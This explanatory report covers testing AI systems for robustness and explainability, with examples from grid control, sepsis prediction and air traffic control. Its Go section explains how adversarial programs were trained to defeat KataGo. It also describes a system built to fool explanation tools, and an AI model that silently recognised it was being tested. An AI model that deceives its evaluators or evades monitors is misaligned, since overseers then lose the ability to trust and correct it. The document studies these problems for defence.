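Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, distinguish three properties that a single test score can conflate. Accuracy is the probability of an acceptable response to an input from a given source. Stability is how little the output changes after a small change to the input. They use "robustness" only for whether performance declines gradually near the edge of the system's intended conditions or just outside them. A control room has to test all three, because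 an assistant that is accurate on last year's records can still be unstable and lack robustness.

The full procedure has seven steps, and each misses something:

| Step | Example for the grid assistant | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the operating domain | At most two lines out of service, all measurements under ten seconds old | Uses that the makers never intended | Conditions that nobody thought to list |
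| Test ordinary variation | Add typical sensor error to recorded cases | Advice that flips for no good reason | Large or systematic changes |
| Test shifts of place, time and population | Use records from another region or a later year | Reliance on local habits | Places and years without records |
| Test rare conditions | Simulate an ice storm with three lines down | Failures too rare to appear in the records | Combinations that nobody simulated, and errors in the simulator |
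| Test deliberate manipulation | Hire a team to feed it false readings | Weak points that chance would seldom reveal | Attacks that the team didn't find |
| Report the worst group | Give separate results for storms and for each region | Failures that the average hides | Groups with too few cases, or that nobody recorded |
| Monitor after deployment | Track errors and how often engineers reject advice | Changes since the tests | Failures too rare to count |

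### Stating the operating domain

The limits of an operating domain have to be measurable, or nobody can tell whether a failure in a storm counts against the vendor's claim. Software can check within a second that no more than two lines are out and that every measurement is fresh, but "normal conditions" is too vague to check.

Larwood and colleagues suggest a warning when the system nears the edge of its operating domain, but this edge may be hard to detect, they say, because an assistant that relies on a frozen sensor, for example, may not register that conditions have changed. They also suggest designing for a safety margin around the expected conditions. The operator of a grid where winter temperatures fall to −15°C might require good performance down to −25°C. But they describe how to validate operating domains as an open research question, so a hospital or grid operator should treat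 the list of conditions as a draft and extend it after every surprise.

### Small changes and what a guarantee covers

Robustness to ordinary variation is the easiest kind to test. Larwood and colleagues give the example of a light that is green when a reading is above 50% and red otherwise. If the reading hovers around 50%, the light flickers. An assistant that alternates between two remedies every few seconds would be just as useless to an engineer with eight minutes left. Designers can often fix this by making the system hold its answer until the input has moved by a set margin.

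Testers can try only some of the possible small changes, so researchers have looked for guarantees that cover all of them. The property they try to guarantee is local robustness. A model F is locally robust at an input x, within a distance ε, if its output stays the same for every input x′ in that range:

F(x′) = F(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

For images, the distance is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Some methods prove this property exactly for small networks, but randomized smoothing also works for large ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave it its standard form:

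1. Add random noise to every pixel value of the image x, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on the noisy image and record its answer.
3. Repeat this many times. The most frequent answer becomes the output of the "smoothed" model.
4. From the counts, calculate pA, a cautious lower estimate of the probability of the top answer, and pB, an upper estimate for the runner-up.
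5. Calculate the radius within which the smoothed model's answer cannot change:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, the two terms are 2.33 and −2.33, and R is about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst network that fits the observed counts. With two possible answers, that network divides the images by a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image a distance d towards the boundary lowers the probability of the top answer from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). The top answer keeps its majority as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(pA), which is again 1.16. The proof requires no assumptions about how the network works, so it applies to networks of any size.

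The guarantee is statistical, because pA comes from a sample. To be 99.9% sure that pA is at least 0.99, an engineer needs 688 noisy runs that all give the same answer. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), smoothing in practice takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and the remaining chance of a false certificate makes the method unsuitable where security must be absolute.

Noise also makes the model less accurate. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed model classified 67% of images correctly at the lowest noise level, and 49% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. At the higher noise level used to certify a radius of 3.0, those figures fell to 44% and 12%.

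The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. As Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a model that gives the same answer to every image would receive a certificate for all of them. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate for the wrong answer.

### Why a new hospital is not a small change

A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one colour value by the full range of 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. Brightening every one of them by a single step, which nobody would notice, moves the image a distance of 1.52. This is outside the radius of 1.16, so the certificate doesn't guarantee that the model's output will stay the same, although it may well do so.

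Engineers call a change in the source of the inputs a distribution shift. For example, a scanner in a new hospital changes every pixel by more than one step, and the hospital may also have older patients, a different mix of diseases and doctors who order tests at different times. A new kind of fault on a power grid alters hundreds of readings together, in a pattern that random noise almost never produces.

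*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani et al., 2026) aims to certify robustness to natural variation instead. The method finds the 500 training images most similar to the input and adds noise only in the directions in which those images differ from one another. For an X-ray, the certified region might then include a slightly larger lesion. In a test on 100 photographs of faces with σ at 0.5, the model recognised smiles correctly and with a certificate in 92% of cases, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. The two certificates cover different regions, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. The method also depends on variation already in the data, and images from existing hospitals don't show the effects of a scanner that none of those hospitals owns.

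Certificates for systems that read text also have a gap in their coverage of text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies the image in a prompt but leaves the words to future work.

### The Epic sepsis model in new hospitals

Somebody has to test a model in another hospital to find out how it performs there. The best-known example is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital software, built the model to score each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

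In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

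The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

The new hospital only partly explains the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition. The model had learned to predict when doctors would notice sepsis, which is a failure of specification fidelity as much as of robustness. *Patient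 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists outside tests of the model with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, using one definition of sepsis throughout. This isolates the effect of place much better:

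| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which an alert catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version performed better than the first at every site, and the lowest AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.82. The second version was therefore also more robust here, although all four sites had first adjusted it to their own past patients.

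Even if a model has a good AUC, a cut-off score that works at one hospital may miss many cases at another. Michigan needs a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's cut-off of 37. The last row of the table concerns the operating domain. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and this excluded almost a third of sepsis cases at Michigan.

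### Rare conditions

Records from other hospitals or regions contain few examples of the worst days, so engineers have to simulate such days, but there are too many possible failures to test them all. A power grid with 1,000 lines and generators has 1,000 ways to lose one of them, 499,500 ways to lose two and about 166 million ways to lose three. At one minute per simulation, one computer would need 347 days to test every pair and 316 years to test every triple.

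Engineers therefore choose the combinations that share a cause, such as lines that could burn in the same forest fire. These tests catch only failures that the engineers can imagine and that the simulator represents.

### Deliberate manipulation and the Go programs

An attacker doesn't choose cases at random, so a system that passes even a million random trials could still fail every time it is attacked. Research on the board game Go demonstrates this most clearly.

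Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. They trained an adversary program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but had no access to the network's internal values.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers blocked this tactic, they trained another adversary with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play far better than any human. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it examined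 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour for a single move.

KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until just one move before. An operator relying on this estimate would have had almost no warning. Leela Zero, another leading program, had the same weakness. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it to beat both programs without a computer's help.

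KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then almost never won, but after further training it won 47% of games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: this special training, nine rounds of alternating attack and retraining, and a network with a different architecture. When the defended programs examined 65,536 positions per move, new adversaries won 56% of games against the first, 42% against the second and 78% against the third.

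The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the program with nine rounds of retraining when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defence during the nine rounds.

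For a control room, this means that a vendor's fix for a known attack is very little evidence of robustness until a new team has tried to get around it. It is also a reason to restrict access to the grid assistant, since anyone who can buy it could practise attacks on it, just as the Go attackers could query a copy of the program as often as they liked.

### Reporting the worst group and watching for drift

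Suppose the assistant gives acceptable advice in 99% of ordinary cases but only 60% of ice-storm cases, and ice storms make up 2% of the test. Its average is 98.2%. Readers who see only that average won't know that the assistant fails in 40% of ice-storm cases, when engineers need it most.

A random test also contains few of the cases that matter. About 20 of 1,000 cases would be ice storms, and even if the system handled all 20 correctly, its failure rate in ice storms could still be 14%. Testers should therefore collect extra storm cases.

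Testers should report performance in the worst group as well as the drop from the average. For example, in *ControlledShifts* (2026), a test of models that predict the movements of other road users, every trained model lost more performance under changed conditions than a naive baseline did, but all of them still performed much better than the baseline. A ranking by relative loss would have undervalued some models, including the one with the lowest collision rate.

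An AI system's performance can change after deployment because the conditions it works in change, which engineers call drift. Counting errors reveals drift only if errors are common. For example, an assistant that makes ordinary errors in 3% of 2,000 recommendations a year makes about five a month. If the control room investigates every month with ten or more errors, it will have a false alarm about once in 31 months. If the error rate doubles, the control room has a slightly better than even chance of noticing within a month. Severe failures are far too rare to monitor this way.

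Monitoring can also mislead when the system influences the outcomes used to judge it. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis partly because clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics for them. An alert may prompt those orders, so a false alarm can look like a correct prediction. They found no change in the sepsis rate after the hospitals adopted the new model, which makes a large effect unlikely, but they know of no standard solution to the problem. Running a model silently before staff see its alerts avoids it, but the researchers couldn't do this with the new version because the hospitals depended on the alerts for care.

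### Are more capable models more robust?

Recent tests suggest that they often are, but too irregularly for anyone to infer robustness from capability.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, gave ten current models 25 professional tasks from finance, consulting and law, and 25 tasks in everyday software. They then repeated each task with a single piece of information missing, wrong or buried among irrelevant material, always leaving a way to succeed. Every model did worse:

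| Model | Professional tasks: clean | Disturbed | Software tasks: clean | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest on clean professional tasks but lost almost half of that score in the robustness test. Kimi-K3 lost only 2.5% of its score on the same tasks, the smallest share of the ten models, but it had started at 40 and still finished behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On average, the three models with the highest general capability lost less than half as much as the others. With only ten models, however, the link between capability and robustness wasn't statistically significant, and a model's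 rank on one set of tasks hardly predicted its rank on the other.

A false description of a software tool did about four times as much damage as adding or removing a tool, because it triggered no error message. A grid database that wrongly lists a breaker as closed would mislead an AI in the same way.

*CAVEAT* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence. It tests whether AI agents choose the best purchase in an online shop designed to steer them away from it. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's models up to GPT-5 never chose it, while GPT-5.5 chose it in 11.7% of cases and GPT-5.6-Sol in 51.7%. At high effort, GPT-5.6-Sol reached 90%. But the models still did worse than when they faced the same choices without the steering.

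*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added one false claim supporting a wrong answer to exam-style medical questions. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on the original questions, 83.5%, but abandoned 65% of its correct answers when the false claim was added. GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and abandoned 36%. False claims that imitated a guideline or another authority were the most effective.

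These figures may be somewhat too high. Clinicians who reviewed a sample thought the original answer was still correct in only 84% of cases, so some of the changed answers may have been reasonable. When the models were also given a true statement supporting the right answer, average accuracy returned to 70.5%, although 18.7% of initially correct answers still changed.

A model's robustness also varies from one judgement to another. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two Chinese models all judged the urgency of cases consistently despite distracting patient stories. But GPT-5 alone reversed a correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases with contradictory information.

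*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that more capable models made worse forecasts in two domains, one of them measles. Among the best models from 16 product lines, the rank correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.53 for measles and −0.68 for the other domain. The result covers a particular kind of forecast, but it rules out any general law that robustness rises with capability.

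None of these tests involved a power grid. Al-Refai and colleagues reviewed AI agents for power systems and three other engineering fields, and found that all four lack both standard tests of trustworthiness and field-specific safety guarantees that hold under distribution shift or attack. Grid operators who want such evidence will probably have to produce it themselves.

### Comparing people on the same cases

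People are not robust either. Larwood and colleagues cite a December 2023 incident in which an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and an air traffic controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to bring it in sooner. An AI assistant that performs worse in an emergency than it usually does may still perform better than a tired controller, but few studies have tested people and AI on the same difficult cases.

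Amateur Go players who would have no chance against the program KataGo can beat the adversarial program that defeats it. This comparison favours the amateurs, because researchers trained the adversary against KataGo, and nobody has spent years of computing time searching for one amateur's weaknesses. But real attackers have the same advantage against AI systems, because they can copy a program and practise on it, which they can't do with an engineer.

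The sepsis data suggest the opposite, though less clearly. Wong, Currey and colleagues also assessed the second version using only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, and when it was right, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians. However, the study counted only patients whom clinicians eventually treated. It therefore excludes anyone whose sepsis they missed, and can't show whether the model or the clinicians miss more cases.

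Zhou and colleagues' averages cover only models. A false claim that looks like a guideline might also mislead a junior doctor, and a hospital could test this by giving its doctors the same questions.

Even when people and machines have equal error rates, a machine can repeat the same error everywhere it is used. Doctors at different hospitals tend to make different mistakes on different days. By August 2025, 731 US hospitals used the second version of Epic's model, so a weakness in it could affect all of them at once.

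A control room can run its own comparison of engineers and the assistant in the simulator. Both would work separately through the same recorded disturbances, some with false breaker positions, under the same deadlines. An engineer who checks the assistant's advice will catch many of its errors if the two fail on different cases, but the check adds little protection if the same false reading misleads both, even if each performs well on average.

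## Judging whether explanations help

An engineer with eight minutes to judge the assistant's advice can't redo the analysis. Vendors may therefore attach an explanation to each recommendation, assuming this helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Experiments give reason to doubt that assumption, so a control room should test the explanations as well as the recommendations. It first has to decide who will read them.

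### Who needs the explanation

Suppose the assistant recommends a switching action, the engineer accepts it and a neighbouring line overloads. Before accepting, the engineer needed a sentence or two on how the action would affect the grid. The developer who has to fix the assistant wants to know what in its design or training data led to the advice, and can spend weeks finding out. An accident investigator has to reconstruct what data the assistant received, which version was running and what the screen showed. This requires records from that day, because an explanation generated later from an updated version describes a different system.

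EASA's concept paper also separates these readers. It puts explanations given during operation under human factors, and explanations for developers and for use after operations under AI assurance.

The University of York's *Explainability* page gives four reasons for wanting an explanation: to justify a decision to assessors or regulators, to correct errors during training, to improve performance, and to discover what affects the learning. The engineer in the control room has a different reason, which is to decide in the next few minutes whether to act. A method that developers find valuable may therefore be of no use to the engineer.

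### NIST's four principles

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out NIST's requirements for any system that is meant to be explainable:

| Principle | Requirement | How the grid assistant could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or process | The screen shows a remedy and nothing else |
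| Meaningful | The intended reader understands the explanation | The screen lists the weights of 400 sensors |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output | The screen names line temperature, but the assistant was copying operators' habits |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when confident enough | It recommends a remedy with four lines out, although its operating domain allows two |

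Explanation accuracy, also called faithfulness, is separate from decision accuracy. A system can explain a wrong decision accurately or a right one inaccurately.

The principles can conflict. A full account of the assistant's calculations would be accurate but useless to someone with only eight minutes. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a tornado warning, which tells people to take action without saying why forecasters expect a tornado. That brief explanation suits people who need to find shelter.

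Phillips and colleagues also apply the principles to people and find that they meet them poorly. They conclude that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable, and that having to put reasons into words can make some judgements worse. An engineer's account of why one remedy looked better than another may therefore be no more faithful than the assistant's.

### Kinds of explanation

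Some models are simple enough to read. A decision tree is a series of questions, and a linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An engineer can follow either from input to output, so the model is its own explanation. This works only for small models, because nobody can follow a tree with 10,000 questions in the time before a power line overloads.

For other models, a separate program can produce an explanation afterwards. A common one, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results to approximate how the complex one behaves near that input. Some other programs highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to the result, and others look for a small change to the input that would have led to a different output. For the grid assistant, such a change might be a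 40-megawatt drop in demand.

SHAP, another common program, divides the credit for an output among the inputs, using a method from game theory. Suppose the assistant estimates the risk of an overload at 10% on a typical day. Today's temperature alone would raise the estimate to 30%, today's demand alone to 20%, and both together to 60%. Temperature adds 20 percentage points if it is counted first and 40 if it is counted second, so its share is the average, 30. Demand adds 10 or 30, so its share is 20. The two shares add up to the full 50-point increase.

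Even this correct calculation is easy to misread. An engineer might conclude that a return to typical temperatures would lower the risk by 30 points, when it would lower the risk by 40, from 60% to 20%.

Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is an incomplete record of how they reached the answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a recent Anthropic model is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

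Finally, researchers can study the activity inside a network directly. This field is called interpretability.

### Testing faithfulness

To test whether an explanation is faithful, testers change the inputs it lists as important and run the model again. Suppose the stated reason for a switching action is the temperature of line 12. Testers lower that temperature in the recorded data, leave everything else alone and see whether the recommendation changes. They then change something the explanation doesn't mention, such as how often operators have accepted this action. If the recommendation depends on the acceptance record but not on the temperature, the explanation is false.

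Phillips and colleagues describe several versions of this test for images. In one, researchers gradually delete the pixels that an explanation marks as most important and measure how far the model's score falls. But images with missing pixels are unlike the model's training images, so the score may fall for that reason alone. Other researchers therefore remove the pixels, retrain the model on the altered images and check whether it performs worse.

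Researchers can also test an explanation by replacing the learned values in part of the network with random numbers. If the same areas of the image stay highlighted, the explanation can't depend on what that part had learned.

Backup measurements on a grid also complicate testing. If two sensors measure the temperature of the same line, changing one reading may not affect the model's output because the model can use the other. Testers have to change both readings together, or they may wrongly conclude that the line's temperature didn't matter.

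A dishonest vendor could also design a system to produce misleading explanations. Phillips and colleagues cite a demonstration in which researchers built a system that recognised the artificial inputs that programs such as LIME generate. It behaved well on those inputs and differently on real cases, so the explanations hid how it worked. Testers can make this harder by using altered cases that closely resemble real records.

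Explanations are easiest to test when they identify a change that would have altered the output. If the screen shows that 40 megawatts less demand would have led to a different recommendation, anyone with access to the assistant can enter the lower figure and see whether the recommendation changes.

An explanation can be faithful even when the advice is bad. If the screen accurately showed that the assistant recommended an action because operators usually accept it, the engineer would have good reason to reject the advice.

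### How far researchers can explain a model's internals

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted its priorities substantially over the previous year, towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including catching unwanted behaviour as it happens and finding its causes afterwards. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

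One newer tool translates a network's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy describes the activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The reconstruction can be good only if the description contains a lot of information about the activity.

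Anthropic used the method to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model had internally recognised that it was being tested but did not say so in its output. Because the method's training rewards good reconstruction but does not directly reward faithfulness, the researchers checked their findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already uses monitors that rely on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

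Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more optimistic about understanding the networks themselves. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because they could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of one early image model. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, blames that model's design and the weak tools of the time. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

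Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is only a first step towards explaining why the assistant chose one substation over another. For now, this research is more useful to developers and investigators than to an engineer working to a deadline.

### Testing usefulness

An explanation is useful to an operator if it leads to better decisions. To measure this, testers give people a mixture of right and wrong outputs, show explanations to only some of the people, and count which outputs each group accepts. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases:

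| | Without explanations | With explanations | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, out of 80 | 68 | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 80 | 80 |

With explanations, correct decisions rise from 78 to 80, so a vendor could truthfully advertise an improvement. But people catch only 4 errors instead of 10, and they could have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every output unread. They also become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Their acceptance rate rises from 85% to 95% for right outputs and from 50% to 80% for wrong ones, so the gap between the two shrinks from 35 percentage points to 15.

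Whether the explanations do more good than harm depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. They prevent 8 needless rejections but lead to 6 more accepted errors, so they do net harm if an accepted error is more than 8/6, or about 1.3, times as harmful as a needless rejection. In the control room, a needless rejection may waste a few minutes of work, while an accepted error could black out a city.

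Testers can also ask people to predict what the model will do with a new or slightly changed input, which Phillips and colleagues describe as a test of whether they understand the model. This test is worth running alongside the count of accepted outputs, because someone might predict the assistant's behaviour perfectly without knowing whether its advice is right.

### What the experiments have found

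Past experiments often resemble the example. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that AI advice improved people's decisions, but that adding explanations did not improve them further. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on AI assistance in general and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

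Today's language models write much more fluent explanations, but this has not solved the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

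None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared. GPT-4o is an old model, but Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and don't expect newer models to produce very different results.

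A November 2026 trial found a small benefit. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people also saw a written explanation, some saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical data, and some saw both:

| What people saw | Accepted when the AI was right | Rejected when the AI was wrong | Correct decisions |
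|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Advice and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| All three | 77% | 35% | 67% |
| Accepting everything, for comparison | 100% | 0% | 75% |

Explanations significantly increased the share of correct decisions because people accepted more of the right advice, but they did not help people spot wrong advice. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice was about 12 percentage points with the advice alone and 13 with all three. Every group would have done better by accepting all the advice, so their checking added no value.

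The separate verdicts had a worse effect. When the two agreed, showing them reduced the share of errors that people caught from 37.5% to 25%. Yet the AI was right 75% of the time whether the verdicts agreed or not. Both came from the same model, so their agreement wasn't independent confirmation. Control room operators could make the same mistake if they treated two displays from one assistant as two independent opinions.

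Mishra and colleagues suggest that these results occurred because the explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict but gave people no new evidence about the car. This suggests that control room explanations should consist of claims an engineer can check. An engineer would have to take "This action relieves line 12" on trust, but could compare the three numbers in "This action lowers line 12 from 104% to 91% of its limit and raises line 15 to 97%" with the simulator.

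Some experiments have had better results. Leichtmann and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations improved people's decisions in a mushroom-picking task. Other researchers have reduced automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, by making acceptance take more effort, but this also makes the work harder.

These participants were also not grid engineers. In the car trial, people who knew more about cars were more likely to reject wrong advice, so trained engineers may catch more errors than online volunteers. Running the same test with a control room's own staff, cases and deadlines would show whether they do.

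### Readable models or accurate ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks designers should build models that don't need to be explained afterwards. Rudin argued in 2019 that an explanation produced afterwards can't match the original model in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, an operator can't tell whether the case on the screen is one of the other 10%. Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. As Phillips and colleagues summarise the argument, people making high-stakes decisions should avoid a model they can't read unless they can prove that no readable model is equally accurate.

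The philosopher Alex John London puts accuracy ahead of explainability in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Theories about why a treatment works are often incomplete or wrong, so London thinks careful evidence of its results matters more. On this view, a hospital may harm patients if it chooses a less accurate model because doctors can understand it.

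If a readable model is just as accurate as an unreadable one, London's argument gives no reason to reject it. London and Rudin disagree about what to do when the readable model is less accurate, or when nobody knows whether it is. Rudin's standard of proof is almost impossible to meet, because nobody can examine every possible readable model. A hospital could instead have developers build the best readable model they can and compare its accuracy with the unreadable model's. If the readable model misses 12 cancers in every 100 and the unreadable one misses 9, the hospital would need to show that being able to read the model prevents at least three misses per 100 cancers.

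London's argument is strongest where results are frequent enough to count and have been counted properly. Widespread use alone doesn't provide that evidence, since Epic's first sepsis model was already widely used when the Michigan study showed how many cases it missed. The case for a readable model is stronger when severe failures are too rare to measure. Aircraft certifiers rely on understanding a design because testing can't show a low enough failure rate, and a readable model gives them a design to examine.

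Operators may benefit less from a readable model than developers and assessors do. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see how a model reached its predictions were sometimes less likely to notice its large errors. The extra detail seems to have distracted them from the case itself. A control room might therefore use a readable model for its developers and assessors but give its engineers a much simpler screen.

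### Project Bluebird

These problems arise in Project Bluebird, a research partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which manages en route air traffic in the UK. The project trains and tests AI agents in a simulator that draws on data from more than 20 million flights.

The case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* concerns one of these agents, a neural network that recommends turns and changes of altitude. It learned by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for keeping aircraft apart, keeping them close to their planned routes and limiting its instructions. The network has only about 8,320 adjustable numbers, enough to fill about 20 printed pages, but reading them wouldn't tell a controller why the agent recommended a left turn.

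The case study describes a hypothetical trial in live London airspace, in which a controller accepts, changes or overrides each of an AI agent's recommendations. The controller would need to know why the agent chose a particular aircraft, moment and size of turn, in terms that match the standard instructions to pilots. Developers would want to know which reward had the most influence and where the agent was uncertain. A regulator would want evidence that links the agent's behaviour to the standards for human controllers.

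One proposed explanation for controllers identifies the aircraft that made the turn necessary and includes the claim that the agent would not have recommended a turn if that aircraft had been five nautical miles farther away. Developers can check this claim by moving the aircraft in the simulator.

The agent also estimates how much reward it can expect from the current situation, and a sudden drop in this estimate might warn the controller of trouble. But a low estimate doesn't mean the agent is about to fail, so researchers would first have to compare these estimates with what happens in real traffic. Controllers also make decisions within seconds, and reading any explanation takes their attention away from the radar screen.

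The rewards themselves may also be wrong. If they give too little weight to a rare but dangerous situation, the agent will handle it badly every time, and explanations of individual recommendations may never reveal why.

The project has published test results for two other agents. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapted the basic course that NATS uses for trainee controllers. One agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts. The other, Falcon, uses an optimisation algorithm to search for safe and efficient flight paths. Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises while an instructor watched and wrote reports. A separate assessor then graded each agent on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. In January 2025, Falcon's only satisfactory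 grade was for coordination, and Hawk had none. In a second test in August, Hawk's only unsatisfactory grade was for safety.

Hawk illustrates how readable rules can help developers. After the assessor criticised its short-term planning, the developers changed its rules so that it identified conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. Its planning grade then rose to satisfactory.

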